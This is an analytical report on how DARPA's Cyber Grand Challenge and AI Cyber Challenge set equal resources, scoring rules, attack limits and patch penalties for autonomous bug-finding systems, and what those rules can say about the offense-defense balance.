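# Resource rules in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

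## The two contests and what equal resources can measure

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended with a final in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended with a final in 2025. Both were contests for software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. Each team entered a cyber reasoning system, a program or more often a large collection of programs that searches other software for flaws an attacker could use, proves that they exist and writes repairs. Teams could not intervene once a final had begun.

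In both finals DARPA gave every team the same resources. Teams had identical computers in 2016 and equal budgets for cloud computing and for commercial language models in 2025. Equal resources make for a fair ranking. Because these systems both break software and protect it, the results might also show whether attack or defense has the advantage, but that depends on exactly what the rules held equal.

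### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA held the 2016 final on August 4 in Las Vegas, alongside the hacker conference DEF CON. More than 100 teams had entered and seven reached the final, where the top three won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to DARPA's *CGC* program page. Play lasted a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event.

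The format was capture the flag, which human hackers have long played against one another. Every player runs a server with the same flawed programs on it, and tries to protect its own copies while breaking into everyone else's. The 2016 programs were written for the contest and ran on an operating system incompatible with any other, so no competing system could rely on prior knowledge of them. The competing systems received each program as compiled machine instructions, without the readable source code.

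A system could send three things to the referee, which was itself software: a replacement for one of its own programs, rules for filtering its network traffic, and a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that demonstrates a flaw. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) describes two accepted kinds of proof. The first kind had to crash a rival's program at an address agreed with the referee, with a second agreed value in one of the processor's registers, which shows that the attacker controls what the program does next. The second kind had to extract secret data from the program's memory. Under the instructions in LegitBS's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, a message that makes a mail server send back four consecutive bytes of a protected page would qualify.

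For each program in each round of play, a team's score was a product:

score = availability × security × evaluation

A single score combined attack and defense, using measures of availability, security and evaluation. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the team's copy of the program slowed down or stopped working properly. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in that copy during the round, and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation was 1 + x/(N − 1), where N is the number of systems in the game and x is the number of rivals in whose copies the team proved a flaw. With seven systems, a team that proved flaws in three of its six rivals' copies had an evaluation score of 1.5.

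### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA launched the second contest in 2023 with the health research agency ARPA-H. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest's design and results, counts 42 teams before the August 2024 semifinal and seven after it. Each of the seven received $2 million (DARPA, 2024). The final had one scored round, which opened in early summer 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, or six days. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on August 8. The top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

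This time the systems received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. Each challenge covered either a whole codebase or a single proposed change to one. The organizers had planted most of the flaws, modeling them on real past ones, but a system could also score points for a previously unknown real flaw.

No system could attack another or see another's repairs. The closest they came to interacting was afterwards, when the organizers tested each team's patches against the proofs that all the teams had found. Besides proofs and patches, a system could submit verdicts on bug reports, some of which were false, and link findings that concerned the same flaw.

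A proof of vulnerability also meant something weaker than in 2016. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required an input that reliably crashes the program when fed in through a harness, a small piece of code supplied with the challenge. For example, a malformed image file that crashes an image library every time would qualify. Crashing a program is often the first step toward taking it over, but much more work can remain after that.

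A patch changes a program to remove a flaw while keeping the program's function, for instance by checking that a message fits into the space reserved for it. In 2016 a patch was a whole replacement binary, and in 2025 it was a set of edits to source code.

Fuzzing, a standard technique in both contests, runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. A fuzzer might flip random bytes in a valid PDF and feed thousands of the damaged copies to a PDF reader. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from ForAllSecure, the company behind one of the 2016 finalists, a speaker likens fuzzing to guessing very quickly and contrasts it with symbolic execution, which works out the right input as if solving an equation. Each guess takes little computation, but fuzzing needs a great many of them, so the number of available processors matters.

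### What an organizer can hold equal

Processors are only one of the things a contest can ration. The two finals between them involved at least six:

- Hardware, such as the identical computers of 2016.
- Money. In 2025 each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits, which it could spend only on calls to commercial language models.
- Time, both for the event as a whole and for each challenge.
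- Information. In 2016 DARPA answered every competitor's question in public, so that no team knew more about the rules than another. It also showed each submitted patch and network filter to all rivals before putting it into effect, a rule it called consensus evaluation.
- Attempts. A system that may try an attack only ten times needs a more reliable attack than one that may try all day.
- The performance cost of a patch. In 2016 a replacement program could use up to 5% more running time than a reference version before its score began to fall.

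Unlike the rest, the last item restricts only the defender. A generous allowance lets a system wrap a program in heavy general-purpose protection without finding the flaw, while a tight one pushes it toward finding the flaw and making a small repair. Two contests could give every team the same machines and hours and still favor defense to very different degrees because their allowances differ. Limits on attempts, by contrast, restrict only the attacker.

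### Fair to the teams, or fair to attack and defense

DARPA hoped for more than a ranking. On the program page for the first contest, it wrote of overturning an "attacker-dominated status quo". Mike Walker, who managed the program, said in a statement from DARPA (2016) that he hoped automation might someday give defense "a chance at a fair fight". Both remarks concern the offense-defense balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. If stopping a $1,000 attack costs $3,000 in searching and patching, the balance favors the attacker by three to one, at least for that piece of software and that level of spending.

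Whether computer security favors attackers or defenders is disputed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. The answer may also depend on scale. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five scales, from a specific system facing a threat up to cyberspace as a whole. A contest over individual programs is near the smallest of these scales.

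The FAQ for the 2016 contest describes capture the flag as "a level playing field" for competitors from around the globe. The phrase sounds a lot like Walker's, but a level field for competitors and a fair fight for defense require different rules.

The finals of both contests had contestant parity, meaning that every team got the same resources. If one team had ten times the computers of another, nobody could tell whether it won through better software or more hardware.

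Neither contest required attack-defense parity, which means giving the attacking and defending sides the same resources. Without parity, or at least a record of what each side used, a successful attack might mean that attacking is easy, or only that the attacker used more resources.

Giving every team the same machines does not guarantee that attack and defense get the same machines, even though every team does both. In a hypothetical contest, two teams, North and South, have 100 machines each, and each team decides how many to use for attack and how many for defense.

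| North's split (attack/defense) | South's split (attack/defense) | North attacks South | South attacks North |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 90 machines against 10 | 90 machines against 10 |
| 10/90 | 10/90 | 10 machines against 90 | 10 machines against 90 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 90 machines against 90 | 10 machines against 10 |

Contestant parity holds in every case. When both teams favor attack, each attack has nine times the machines of the defense it meets, so frequent break-ins would be unsurprising even if defense needed fewer machines to succeed. When both favor defense, the advantage shifts to the defenders. When the teams choose opposite splits, each attack meets a defense of equal size, but one fight involves far more machines than the other, and nobody planned either matchup.

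A reader could not see any of this in the scores. Under the 2016 formula, a team with a fully working program gets 2 points if it keeps all its rivals out and breaks none of their programs. It also gets 2 points if a rival breaks its program and it breaks every rival's. The separate security and evaluation scores distinguish these two cases, but they don't measure how many machine-hours the team used.

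Attack and defense resources are also hard to separate because much of the work serves both. When a fuzzer finds a crash, that crash is a starting point for both an attack and a patch. If one system does both jobs, there may be no good way to decide whether the fuzzer's hours count as attack or defense. An organizer who wanted attack-defense parity would have to use one system that only attacks and another that only defends, each with its own budget. In 2025 there was no attacking side to equip, so resources did not have to be split between attacker and defender.

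### One budget, one point

Suppose an organizer did separate the roles and gave each side $10,000. The contest would then show how often attacks succeed at that budget. That result would be useful, but it is only one point on the cost curve that describes the offense-defense balance. The curve gives the amount a defender must spend to keep out an attacker with a given budget. Tracing it takes many runs with different budgets on both sides.

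There is good reason to doubt that the single point reveals even the general direction. In *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models, including one of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, to study what happens as both sides of a conflict invest more. The models suggest that growing investment favors offense while spending is low and defense once spending is high enough.

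A small calculation, invented here for illustration, shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search it with equal budgets, and each has the same chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender patches whatever it finds. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For a single flaw the chance of that is p(1 − p), so for ten flaws, if all the searches are independent:

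P(attack succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

With tiny budgets (p = 0.01), the attack succeeds only about 9% of the time because the attacker rarely finds anything. The success rate rises to 61% at p = 0.1 and peaks at 94% at p = 0.5. Beyond that, the defender leaves fewer flaws behind, and the rate falls to 61% at p = 0.9 and 9% at p = 0.99.

Two organizers whose budgets correspond to p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 would both report that attacks succeed 61% of the time, but a little more money for everyone would help the attackers in the first contest and the defenders in the second. These numbers are rough. Two sides with similar tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which helps the defender, while real patches sometimes fail or arrive late, which helps the attacker. Even after correcting for these effects, a result at one budget would not show how the success rate changes across budgets.

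It also matters whether the budget affected the result. A limit is binding if the system would have done better with more of the resource. For example, two systems might each have $1,000 of model credits. One stops at $400 because it has run out of things to try, and another $1,000 wouldn't help it. The other spends all its credits and would have found two more flaws with twice the money. The budget is binding only for the second system. The first may still be limited by something else, such as a deadline or what its designers knew how to build.

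Unspent money is therefore fairly good evidence that the budget did not limit the system, unless the system was holding some back for later challenges. Spending the whole budget is much weaker evidence that more money would have helped, because a fuzzer will keep every processor busy for as long as it runs, even if it found its last new crash in the first hour. The direct test is to run the same system on the same challenges with a larger budget and see whether it finds or fixes anything more.

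## From one rack per team to identical machines, 2013 to 2016

DARPA originally planned to have each team in the Cyber Grand Challenge final bring its own rack of equipment and connect it to the contest network at the venue, so the teams' computers could differ. In its December 2013 FAQ, DARPA told prospective teams that each system had to fit in a single standard 42U rack, a metal frame that holds servers in a data center. A standard rack is 19 inches wide, and 42U means it has 42 slots of 1.75 inches each, enough for about six feet of stacked equipment.

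The rule limited a system's physical size, which is only loosely related to its computing power. One team could have filled its six feet with the newest processors while another used secondhand machines. DARPA promised to publish details of power and cooling later, which might have narrowed the gap a little, since a rack full of fast processors needs a lot of both.

In August 2014 DARPA gave finalists the option of competing on a cluster it would provide, with "hundreds" of processor cores, instead of bringing their own rack. A core is the part of a processor chip that runs one stream of instructions, so a cluster with 500 cores can run about 500 fuzzers at full speed. The offer guaranteed a minimum for teams that couldn't afford much hardware, but teams could still compete with unequal hardware, because any team could try to fit more computing power into its one rack than DARPA's cluster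 had.

### When the choice disappeared

All seven finalists ended up using DARPA's machines. It is unclear exactly when the alternative stopped being available, because DARPA never withdrew it in the FAQ, though it marked some other outdated answers as obsolete.

The option probably ended in the second half of 2015. That July, after the qualifier, DARPA (2015) announced that the finalists could use a "digital arena" to practice against dummy opponents. UC Santa Barbara's *The Ultimate Capture the Flag Game* describes the arena as cloud-based. In FAQ answers from December 2015, DARPA wrote as if every finalist was already developing on DARPA's cluster, and told teams what to do when a computer in it failed. The instructions for the final covered only DARPA's machines. Either DARPA closed the option during those months, or no finalist took it up and it lapsed.

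DARPA gave no reason in the FAQ, but some are easy to guess. Identical machines make the ranking fairer and are easier to police, since a team could hide a radio in a rack it built itself. The equipment in the final also needed more electricity than the hotel could supply, and seven homemade racks would each have had different power and cooling requirements.

### Hardware in the 2015 qualifier

DARPA set no such limits for the qualifier. The event ran over the internet for 24 hours on June 3, 2015, and teams could keep their computers anywhere. Even when DARPA visited successful teams afterwards to watch their systems work, some of the hardware could be elsewhere.

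Extra hardware could be of little use to a team. According to *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the security firm Trail of Bits rented 297 large servers from Amazon when 17 would have been comfortably enough. It had prepared for a thousand programs, each with gigabytes of recorded network traffic, but DARPA sent out only 131 programs and no huge recordings. The firm also ran three complete copies of its system in different parts of the United States in case an entire Amazon region failed, but none did. If the copies were the same size, each had 99 servers, about six times what the work required.

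By its own account, Trail of Bits ranked second for verified bugs and fourth for the security of its patches, but came ninth overall and missed the final by two places because its patched programs ran too slowly. DARPA kept its performance-measuring tools secret, and the firm's own tests had badly underestimated how much processor time the patches used. The firm expected a score of 106, enough for second place, but got 21.36.

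Teams could get official measurements of their patches at two practice events before the qualifier, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after both. More development time might therefore have taken it to the final. More servers would not have, though hardware could have limited a team with only a few machines.

### The machines in the final

For the final, the supplier Advanced HPC built eight racks, one for each team and a spare. Each rack contained 64 nodes, separate computers connected by a network.

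| | One node | One team's rack |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon processors (2.5 GHz) | 2 | 128 |
| Memory | 256 GB | 16 TB |
| Hard disk space | 2 TB | 128 TB |

The Register's *Game over, security researchers* gives the same totals for processors and memory. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the group that finished third, also gives the number of nodes as 64.

The number of cores per team is less certain. Pellerin (2016), writing for the Defense Department's news service, reported about 1,000, and The Register reported over a thousand. Both figures are consistent with the 128 processors, since each processor has several cores. Eight cores per processor would make 1,024, which fits both reports. Ten would make 1,280, which fits The Register's wording better than Pellerin's. All of these numbers are well above the "hundreds" of cores that DARPA had offered in 2014.

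The 16 TB of memory was split among nodes with 256 GB each, so a team that needed more than 256 GB for a task had to divide the work across several nodes. Teams could use the whole rack for analysis, because under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) the programs they were defending ran on a separate host, whose hardware and operating system they could not change.

Air could not cool this much equipment in a ballroom, so the racks used liquid cooling. Each could draw up to 22 kilowatts, according to Advanced HPC, and the whole installation needed 250 kilowatts. The Register reported that each team's machine used 250 gallons of water per minute, but that was more likely the total for the room, because at that rate 22 kilowatts would warm the water by only about a third of a degree Celsius.

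### What identical machines left unequal

Identical racks gave the teams the same computing power for about a day. The teams had been preparing since June 2014, more than two years before the final, and their money, staff and existing software differed widely.

DARPA offered two ways to enter. On the proposal track, it chose teams based on written proposals and planned to pay each team $750,000 for each of two 12-month phases. On the open track, teams funded themselves until the qualifier, and those that reached the final received a $750,000 prize. Proposal-track teams could not win that prize but kept their funding. Every finalist therefore had roughly $750,000 from DARPA for the last year of work, and the proposal-track teams had also received about that much for the year before.

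DARPA reported that seven teams received proposal funding. Three of them, CodeJitsu, ForAllSecure and TECHx, reached the final. The other four finalists, CSDS, DeepRed, disekt and Shellphish, came through the open track. The funding figures exclude whatever the teams raised themselves. DeepRed, for example, consisted of engineers from the large defense contractor Raytheon.

ForAllSecure and TECHx took first and second place, so the early money may have helped. But DARPA had picked these teams for their proposals, and they already had a lead in technology. The spectators' guide, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, traces ForAllSecure's technology to more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon University. TECHx's two partner organizations had already built a tool that automatically hardens software against attack. Seven finalists are too few to separate the effect of the funding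 from that of the earlier work.

Team size varied as well. The guide lists two people for CSDS and 17 for CodeJitsu. Shellphish grew from 10 members to 13, most of them graduate students with other research to do. Each member spent a little under three months on the system for the final. The team's entry for the qualifier had taken two and a half weeks.

Shellphish put off connecting the parts of its system until the last minute. A few days before the final, its members found that their scheduling software could not start tasks fast enough to keep up with the queue. They had time for workarounds but not for a proper repair, and Team Shellphish reported that the fault left some of the hardware underused. A rival with a better scheduler would have got more computing out of an identical rack.

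DARPA gave every finalist some chance to find such faults. It required three trials against a simulated opponent, but these mainly tested whether a system could work with the contest's software. Teams could pass them with patches and attacks written by hand. DARPA also ran practice matches at unannounced times. Because the teams shared one practice setup, each match lasted only about 30 minutes, compared with more than nine hours for the final. A problem that built up over several hours might never appear during these matches.

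### Cutting the teams off

Until the last week, teams could reach their machines remotely. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) gave this schedule for ending that access, in Las Vegas time:

- July 28: DARPA would begin moving the machines onto the stage. Every system had to be ready to compete before then, because the move might damage something and access might never come back.
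- August 1, 3 p.m.: DARPA would try to restore access.
- August 3, 3 p.m.: Access would end. DARPA would remove the cables and start to certify the air gap, the physical separation between the machines and every outside network.
- August 4, 9 a.m.: The final would begin.

Only the referees and DARPA's program manager could cross the air gap, and nobody could take a wireless device across it. Advanced HPC describes a robot that got match data out to the audience by carrying CDs from inside the gap to a disc reader outside, which left no connection for a team to misuse.

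The systems also got no special signal that the final had begun. During the 18 hours after disconnection, DARPA might run them through several matches, only one of which would count. A system therefore had to treat every match as the real one. It also had to delete the old data after each match, since a disk full of crash files from a rehearsal could cause problems the next morning.

During the qualifier, team members could reboot a crashed server or fix a bug in their own code, as long as they had not learned anything from studying the challenges. In September 2015 DARPA asked for comments on whether to allow repairs during the final too. Under one proposal, a team could have taken its system offline to fix it, but would have earned no further points on programs already released. DARPA decided against repairs in May 2016, about ten weeks before the final.

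### Spare capacity as insurance

Things could easily go wrong after the teams lost access, and DARPA's FAQ listed coolant leaks, power failures and overheating among the risks. DARPA would replace a broken node during the months of development if the warranty allowed, but not during the final, and it kept no backups of the disks. One team asked whether it could specify the order in which its nodes would power up after a cold start, and DARPA refused.

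A hardware failure would not automatically stop the match either. If the program manager judged a failure catastrophic, the referees might try to reinstall the team's system. Teams could submit a sealed DVD or Blu-ray disc with instructions for this, but doing so was optional and guaranteed nothing. The referees would follow the instructions without the team's help, and DARPA warned that complicated instructions would make failure more likely.

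Even very reliable computers are a concern when there are 64 of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each node has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the final, independently of the others:

P(at least one of 64 nodes fails) = 1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

A system that needs every node to work would then have a 6% chance of breaking down. The chance of at least one failure across all seven teams' 448 nodes would be about 36%. A team could protect itself by letting any node take over the work of any other, but it then had to keep extra copies of important data and use some computing power to check that everything was still running.

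Team Shellphish's system kept all its shared data in one database. To guard against failures, the team ran five copies of it on five nodes spread around the rack. If the main copy failed, a monitoring program would put another in charge and start a replacement on a healthy node. Almost every other component could stop at any moment and restart elsewhere. In principle, the other four copies of the database were needed only if something failed. They took up at most 4 of the 64 nodes, or about 6% of the rack, and less if those nodes also did other work. The programming time this setup required may have been a bigger sacrifice than the nodes for a team already short of time.

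Another finalist, which the FAQ does not name, tested its system with a "Chaos Monkey", a program that shut down nodes, corrupted memory and disks, and killed running processes at random. The team complained that this was hurting its results in practice matches and asked whether those results would count toward the final. DARPA said they would not.

Spare nodes protect against hardware failures but help much less with software bugs, because every copy of the software has the same bugs. Bugs affected play in the final, and at least one system was offline for much of the second half.

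The need for spare hardware also makes the hardware figures harder to interpret. A node that held a spare database was neither attacking nor defending, and each team decided how many nodes to use this way. The amount of computing left for finding and fixing flaws could therefore differ among the seven teams, even though their racks were identical. In ordinary security work, someone can restart a crashed server, so less of the hardware would have to be kept in reserve.

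## Time, memory and patching limits inside the 2016 final

Each finalist could use its rack however it liked, but only its attacks, patches and network filters could affect the score, and DARPA limited all three. Attacks had to be small and short, and a system could make only a limited number of them. Patches and filters took longer to come into effect. A team lost points when it installed them, and kept losing points if they slowed a program down too much.

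### One round of play

In its FAQ, DARPA set a minimum of 240 seconds for each round of the final and 30 seconds for the break after it. The Register reported 270-second rounds with 30-second breaks, which would add up to eight hours over 96 rounds. By Lunge Technology's times, the final took 9 hours and 12 minutes, or about 5 minutes and 45 seconds per round, so some rounds or breaks must have run longer than The Register reported.

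Accounts also disagree about the number of rounds, with Team Shellphish giving 95 and Lunge Technology 96. The correct number is 96. In *the only winning move*, an analysis of DARPA's raw score data, fuzyll (2016) found 96 folders numbered 0 to 95, so anyone who went by the last number would count one round too few.

DARPA added and removed challenges during the final. It allowed for up to 30 in play at once, though fuzyll found that there were usually 15. DARPA planned to keep each challenge in play for at least 10 rounds, and would not bring one back after removing it. By fuzyll's counts, the final's 82 challenges stayed in play for an average of about 17 rounds, or 100 minutes.

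The systems did not know in advance when a challenge would leave the game. DARPA promised to publish, before the final, a cryptographic commitment to its schedule. This code would keep the schedule secret but let anyone check afterwards that nobody had changed the schedule.

The table shows what happened to a new challenge if a team acted as fast as the rules allowed.

| Round | Attack | Patch |
|---|---|---|
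| 1 | The system submits an attack | The system submits a patch |
| 2 | The attack runs against rivals | The original program is still running |
| 3 | The attack does not run while the team installs its patch | The program is down, and rivals can download the patch |
| 4 | The attack can run again | The patched program runs |

An attack could therefore take effect after one round, but a patch could take effect only after three rounds for a new challenge, or two for one that had been in play longer. Even a system that repaired a new challenge instantly had to leave the flawed original exposed in round 2.

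### Limits on attacks

A proof of vulnerability in the final was a small program that the referee ran for the attacker. DARPA limited each run, called a throw, to 15 seconds and 64 MiB of memory. A system could make ten throws per round at each rival's copy of a program. The referee saved nothing between throws, so an attack could not gather information in one throw and use it in the next.

These limits did not apply to the search for a flaw, which could use the whole rack and its 16 TB of memory. But some attacks have to do calculations while they run, such as working out how the target's output depends on its input. Team Shellphish needed an equation solver for this. Z3, which it used for its main analysis, was too large and complicated to fit, so the team adapted another solver, Boolector, and put it in every attack.

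Ten throws was a fairly generous allowance for an attack that worked only some of the time. If each throw has a chance r of succeeding, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one success in a round) = 1 − (1 − r)^10

An attack with r = 0.2 would succeed in 89% of rounds. Even one with r = 0.05 would succeed in 40%.

Systems lost no points for failed throws, so they had little reason to limit them. With 15 challenges in play and six rivals, a system could make 900 throws in a round. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by designers of the scoring system, reports that one team's system guessed at rivals' secret data when it had no working attack, and once guessed correctly.

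The main drawback of attacking was that the victim could try to reconstruct the attack and reuse it, because each system received a copy of its rivals' network traffic to its own host. Price and colleagues point out that a team relying on attack alone would lose its advantage if a victim succeeded.

### The performance cost of a patch

The referee tested each patched program by sending it ordinary requests. The program's functionality score depended on how many of these tests it passed, and its performance score depended on how much extra computing it used. Availability, one of the three factors in the overall score, was the lower of these two scores.

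DARPA allowed some overhead before the performance score began to fall:

| | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 40% | 20% |
| Running time | 10% | 5% |
| Memory use | 10% | 5% |

According to Price and colleagues, a patch's overhead penalty depended only on the largest of three figures, which were the percentage increases in running time and memory use and a quarter of the percentage increase in file size. For example, a patch that added 16% to file size, 3% to running time and 2% to memory use had a worst overhead of 4% and incurred no penalty. If it had added 30% to running time instead of 3%, it would have been penalized for a 30% overhead, and reducing its file size or memory use would not have helped.

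Once a patch exceeded the allowance, the penalty grew faster than the overhead. In the qualifier, a patch that doubled running time or memory use reduced availability to zero. Team Shellphish complained that DARPA did not disclose the final's formula beforehand, so teams knew how much overhead they could add without penalty but not how large the penalty would be if they added more.

The sources disagree about which version of a program DARPA used as the baseline for judging patches. In its FAQ, DARPA said it used a version that a human expert had patched. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives the same baseline and adds that competitors could approximate it with the unpatched original. Price and colleagues describe the unpatched original as the baseline. For most patches, the difference between the two baselines was probably small. If the expert's repair added 1% to running time,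 a rival patch could be about 6% slower than the original and still be within 5% of the expert's version.

Memory was a particular problem because the programs were small. An operating system allocates memory in pages, blocks of 4,096 bytes on these processors, and DARPA counted whole pages. If a program used ten pages, a patch that needed one more added 10%. Only a program with at least 20 pages could add one and stay within the allowance.

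The organizers therefore padded every program with an embedded PDF and a useless calculation over its contents, which made the baseline larger. Teams could discover the padding during testing and remove it, leaving room for heavy general-purpose protection. Price and colleagues found that many patched programs used fewer resources than the reference versions. The 5% allowance may not have constrained teams that knew about the padding.

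### Downtime and consensus evaluation

Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round. During that round, the referee sent it no test requests and ran no attacks against it, and the team scored zero for it. According to Team Shellphish, the patching team's own attacks on rivals' copies of the program did not run either.

Every rival could download the patch in the same round. DARPA based this rule, known as consensus evaluation, on Shannon's maxim that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Without the rule, a team could have left a flaw in place and rearranged the program's memory so that existing attacks failed. Team Shellphish had used this kind of trick in the qualifier, where attackers had no chance to adapt.

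A fast rival could download a patch, find a way around it and submit a new attack in the round before the patch took effect. The attack would then run in the patch's first round. DARPA showed each patch to all six rivals, but only the target saw an attack's traffic.

A rival could also copy the patch. This saved the work of finding and fixing the flaw, but the copier still lost a round to downtime, and its version started at least one round after the original. The copier also had to trust a competitor's program, which could contain a back door, a way in that only the patch's author knew. In interviews after the final, Price and colleagues learned that several teams had hidden back doors in their patches, though no rival installed one of these programs.

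Even studying a rival's patch was risky, because teams could add code to their patches that crashed or slowed analysis tools, and DARPA declined to provide extra protection. Team Shellphish did not dare to run its heavier analysis on rivals' patches and knew of no team that did. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced.

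DEF CON's human capture-the-flag contest adopted the same rule for 2016 and 2017, according to *Finals* (2017) by LegitBS, which organized the contest.

### The shared network filter

A filter could stop an attack without changing the program. Teams wrote filters in a simplified version of the rule language used by Snort, an open-source tool that inspects network traffic. A rule might block any message containing a certain sequence of bytes. DARPA hid the source of each connection, so a system could not block a rival's address and had to distinguish attacks from ordinary test requests by their content.

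A new filter caused the same round of downtime as a patch, and rivals could download it too. Any delay the filter added to the program's responses also counted toward the program's overhead. One device ran the filters for all of a team's programs, so a heavy filter for one could slow down the rest. One team noticed this in testing and asked for a separate virtual device for each program, but DARPA refused, saying that defenders of real networks face the same constraint.

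The organizers measured a filter's effect by elapsed time, a choice Price and colleagues later regretted. When a program finishes very quickly, tiny delays elsewhere in the computer or network can look like a large slowdown. The organizers had to move their whole infrastructure to a different operating system to get repeatable results. Teams also had trouble predicting a filter's effect, and Team Shellphish reported that this uncertainty kept all but two teams from using filters.

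### The score for one program

A team's score for one program in one round was availability (0 to 1) times security (1 or 2) times evaluation (1 to 2), with a maximum of 4. DARPA multiplied this score by 100, but the examples here leave out that factor.

An attacker earned more for each extra victim. A defender lost the same amount whether one rival broke in or all six did.

Price and colleagues illustrate the formula with a game between two teams, one of which does nothing. The last column below extends their example to a rival that attacks but does not patch. In both cases, all attacks and patches work perfectly, and the figures exclude downtime.

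| Team's strategy | Rival does nothing | Rival attacks but does not patch |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 4 | 2 |
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 |

In the final, defending earned extra points only if a rival had a working attack, because the organizers left all the attacking to the competitors. In the qualifier, the organizers had tested every patch against their own proofs of vulnerability, so a good patch always earned points.

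### When a patch paid for itself

Whether to patch was therefore partly a bet on what rivals would find. Suppose a program has T rounds left in play, counting the round of downtime, and rivals would break into the original version in a fraction q of them. If the team leaves the program alone, it earns 2 points in each quiet round and 1 in each round with a break-in, for a total of 2T − qT. A perfect patch earns nothing in the first round and 2 points in every later one, for a total of 2T − 2. Patching pays only if:

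qT > 2

The patch has to prevent more than two rounds of break-ins to make up for the downtime, so with 20 rounds left, q must be above 0.10.

The patch has to prevent more break-ins if it slows the program. With availability A, it earns 2A(T − 1), so patching pays only if:

q > 2 − 2A(T − 1)/T

For example, with T = 20 and A = 0.9 the patch earns 34.2 points, while the original earns 40 − 20q. Rivals would have to break in more than 29% of the time for the patch to be worthwhile. The thresholds for some other cases are:

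| Rounds left | A = 1 | A = 0.95 | A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 29% | 38% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| 40 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

With 20 rounds left and availability below about 0.53, a patch loses points even if rivals would otherwise break in every round.

The team's own attacks do not change these thresholds as long as they succeed at a steady rate. A constant Evaluation factor E multiplies both totals, so it cancels when E × 2A(T − 1) is compared with E × (2T − qT). If the success rate varies, the timing of the downtime matters, because a round of downtime loses the team 4 points while it is breaking into all six rivals' copies and 2 points while it is breaking into none.

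A team could also wait and patch only after a rival broke in. A team that patches immediately loses 2 points for certain, while one that waits loses nothing unless a break-in occurs. If one does and the system detects it within the same round, the team loses 3 points, 1 for the break-in and 2 for the downtime. If many rounds remain and break-ins would otherwise continue, waiting is better unless the chance of a break-in is above two thirds. If the system needs one more round to detect the break-in, the loss rises to 4 points and the threshold falls to one half.

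Competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 challenges, and Price and colleagues conclude that patching in response to attacks would have produced higher scores. But to do that, a system had to know when an attack had succeeded. The referee told each team when its programs crashed, but Team Shellphish found that a crash did not reliably indicate a successful attack.

### Points and the offense-defense balance

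Full success in attack and in defense each doubled a team's score for a program, because the designers wanted teams to be good at both. This equal weighting does not mean that the two were equally difficult or needed the same amount of computing.

With different weights, the same programs and systems would have produced different scores. If Security had been 3 for an unbroken program instead of 2, a perfect patch would have had to prevent more than 1.5 rounds of break-ins, instead of more than 2, to raise a team's score. With no downtime, preventing any break-in would have been enough. Either change could have affected how often teams patched, though neither would have made a flaw harder to find or easier to fix.

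The penalties for delay and overhead also fell mainly on the defender. A slow patch lost points in every round, while a slow attack lost none if it finished within 15 seconds. Attackers were limited to ten short throws, but that limit can't be directly compared with the defender's 5% performance allowance. If a team scored well without patching, its rivals may have had few working attacks, or the downtime for patching may have lost more points than the patch would have saved.

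Counts of successful attacks are more informative than total points because they don't depend directly on the scoring weights. The weights still affected these counts indirectly, since a team deciding whether to patch had to consider how patching would affect its score.

### The organizers' reasons and the objections

Much of the argument for these rules was that they were realistic. Price and colleagues argue that real organizations rarely tolerate downtime, and that many security products have not been widely adopted because they slow software down. The organizers chose the 5% allowance to match what industry would accept, citing the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defensive technology.

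They also wanted to stop teams from constantly replacing their programs. A small change can make an attack fail without removing the flaw, so a system might have stayed safe by fielding a slightly different version every few minutes. Team Shellphish lost many points to downtime but agreed that some deterrent was critical, because simple patches break attacks easily.

When a team complained that the memory and file-size limits were too strict, DARPA replied that a human expert had already patched every program successfully. DARPA compared the systems with the expert's version, so it only asked them for repairs that a person had already made.

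Other choices were meant to prevent cheating. The qualifier was open to many teams over the internet, and DARPA worried that someone might register dummy teams to submit programs with secret flaws for the main team to "discover". The qualifier therefore gave no extra credit for breaking several teams' patched programs with the same proof. The final did reward breaking each additional team's program, presumably because DARPA already knew the seven finalists, which made cheating less of a risk.

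The downtime rule may not have been realistic. One round of downtime was about 6% of the average program's time in play, which would be about three weeks a year for a server that runs all year. Restarting a real service after an update often takes only seconds or minutes. The comparison is loose, though, because the contest also compressed attacks and repairs into a shorter time.

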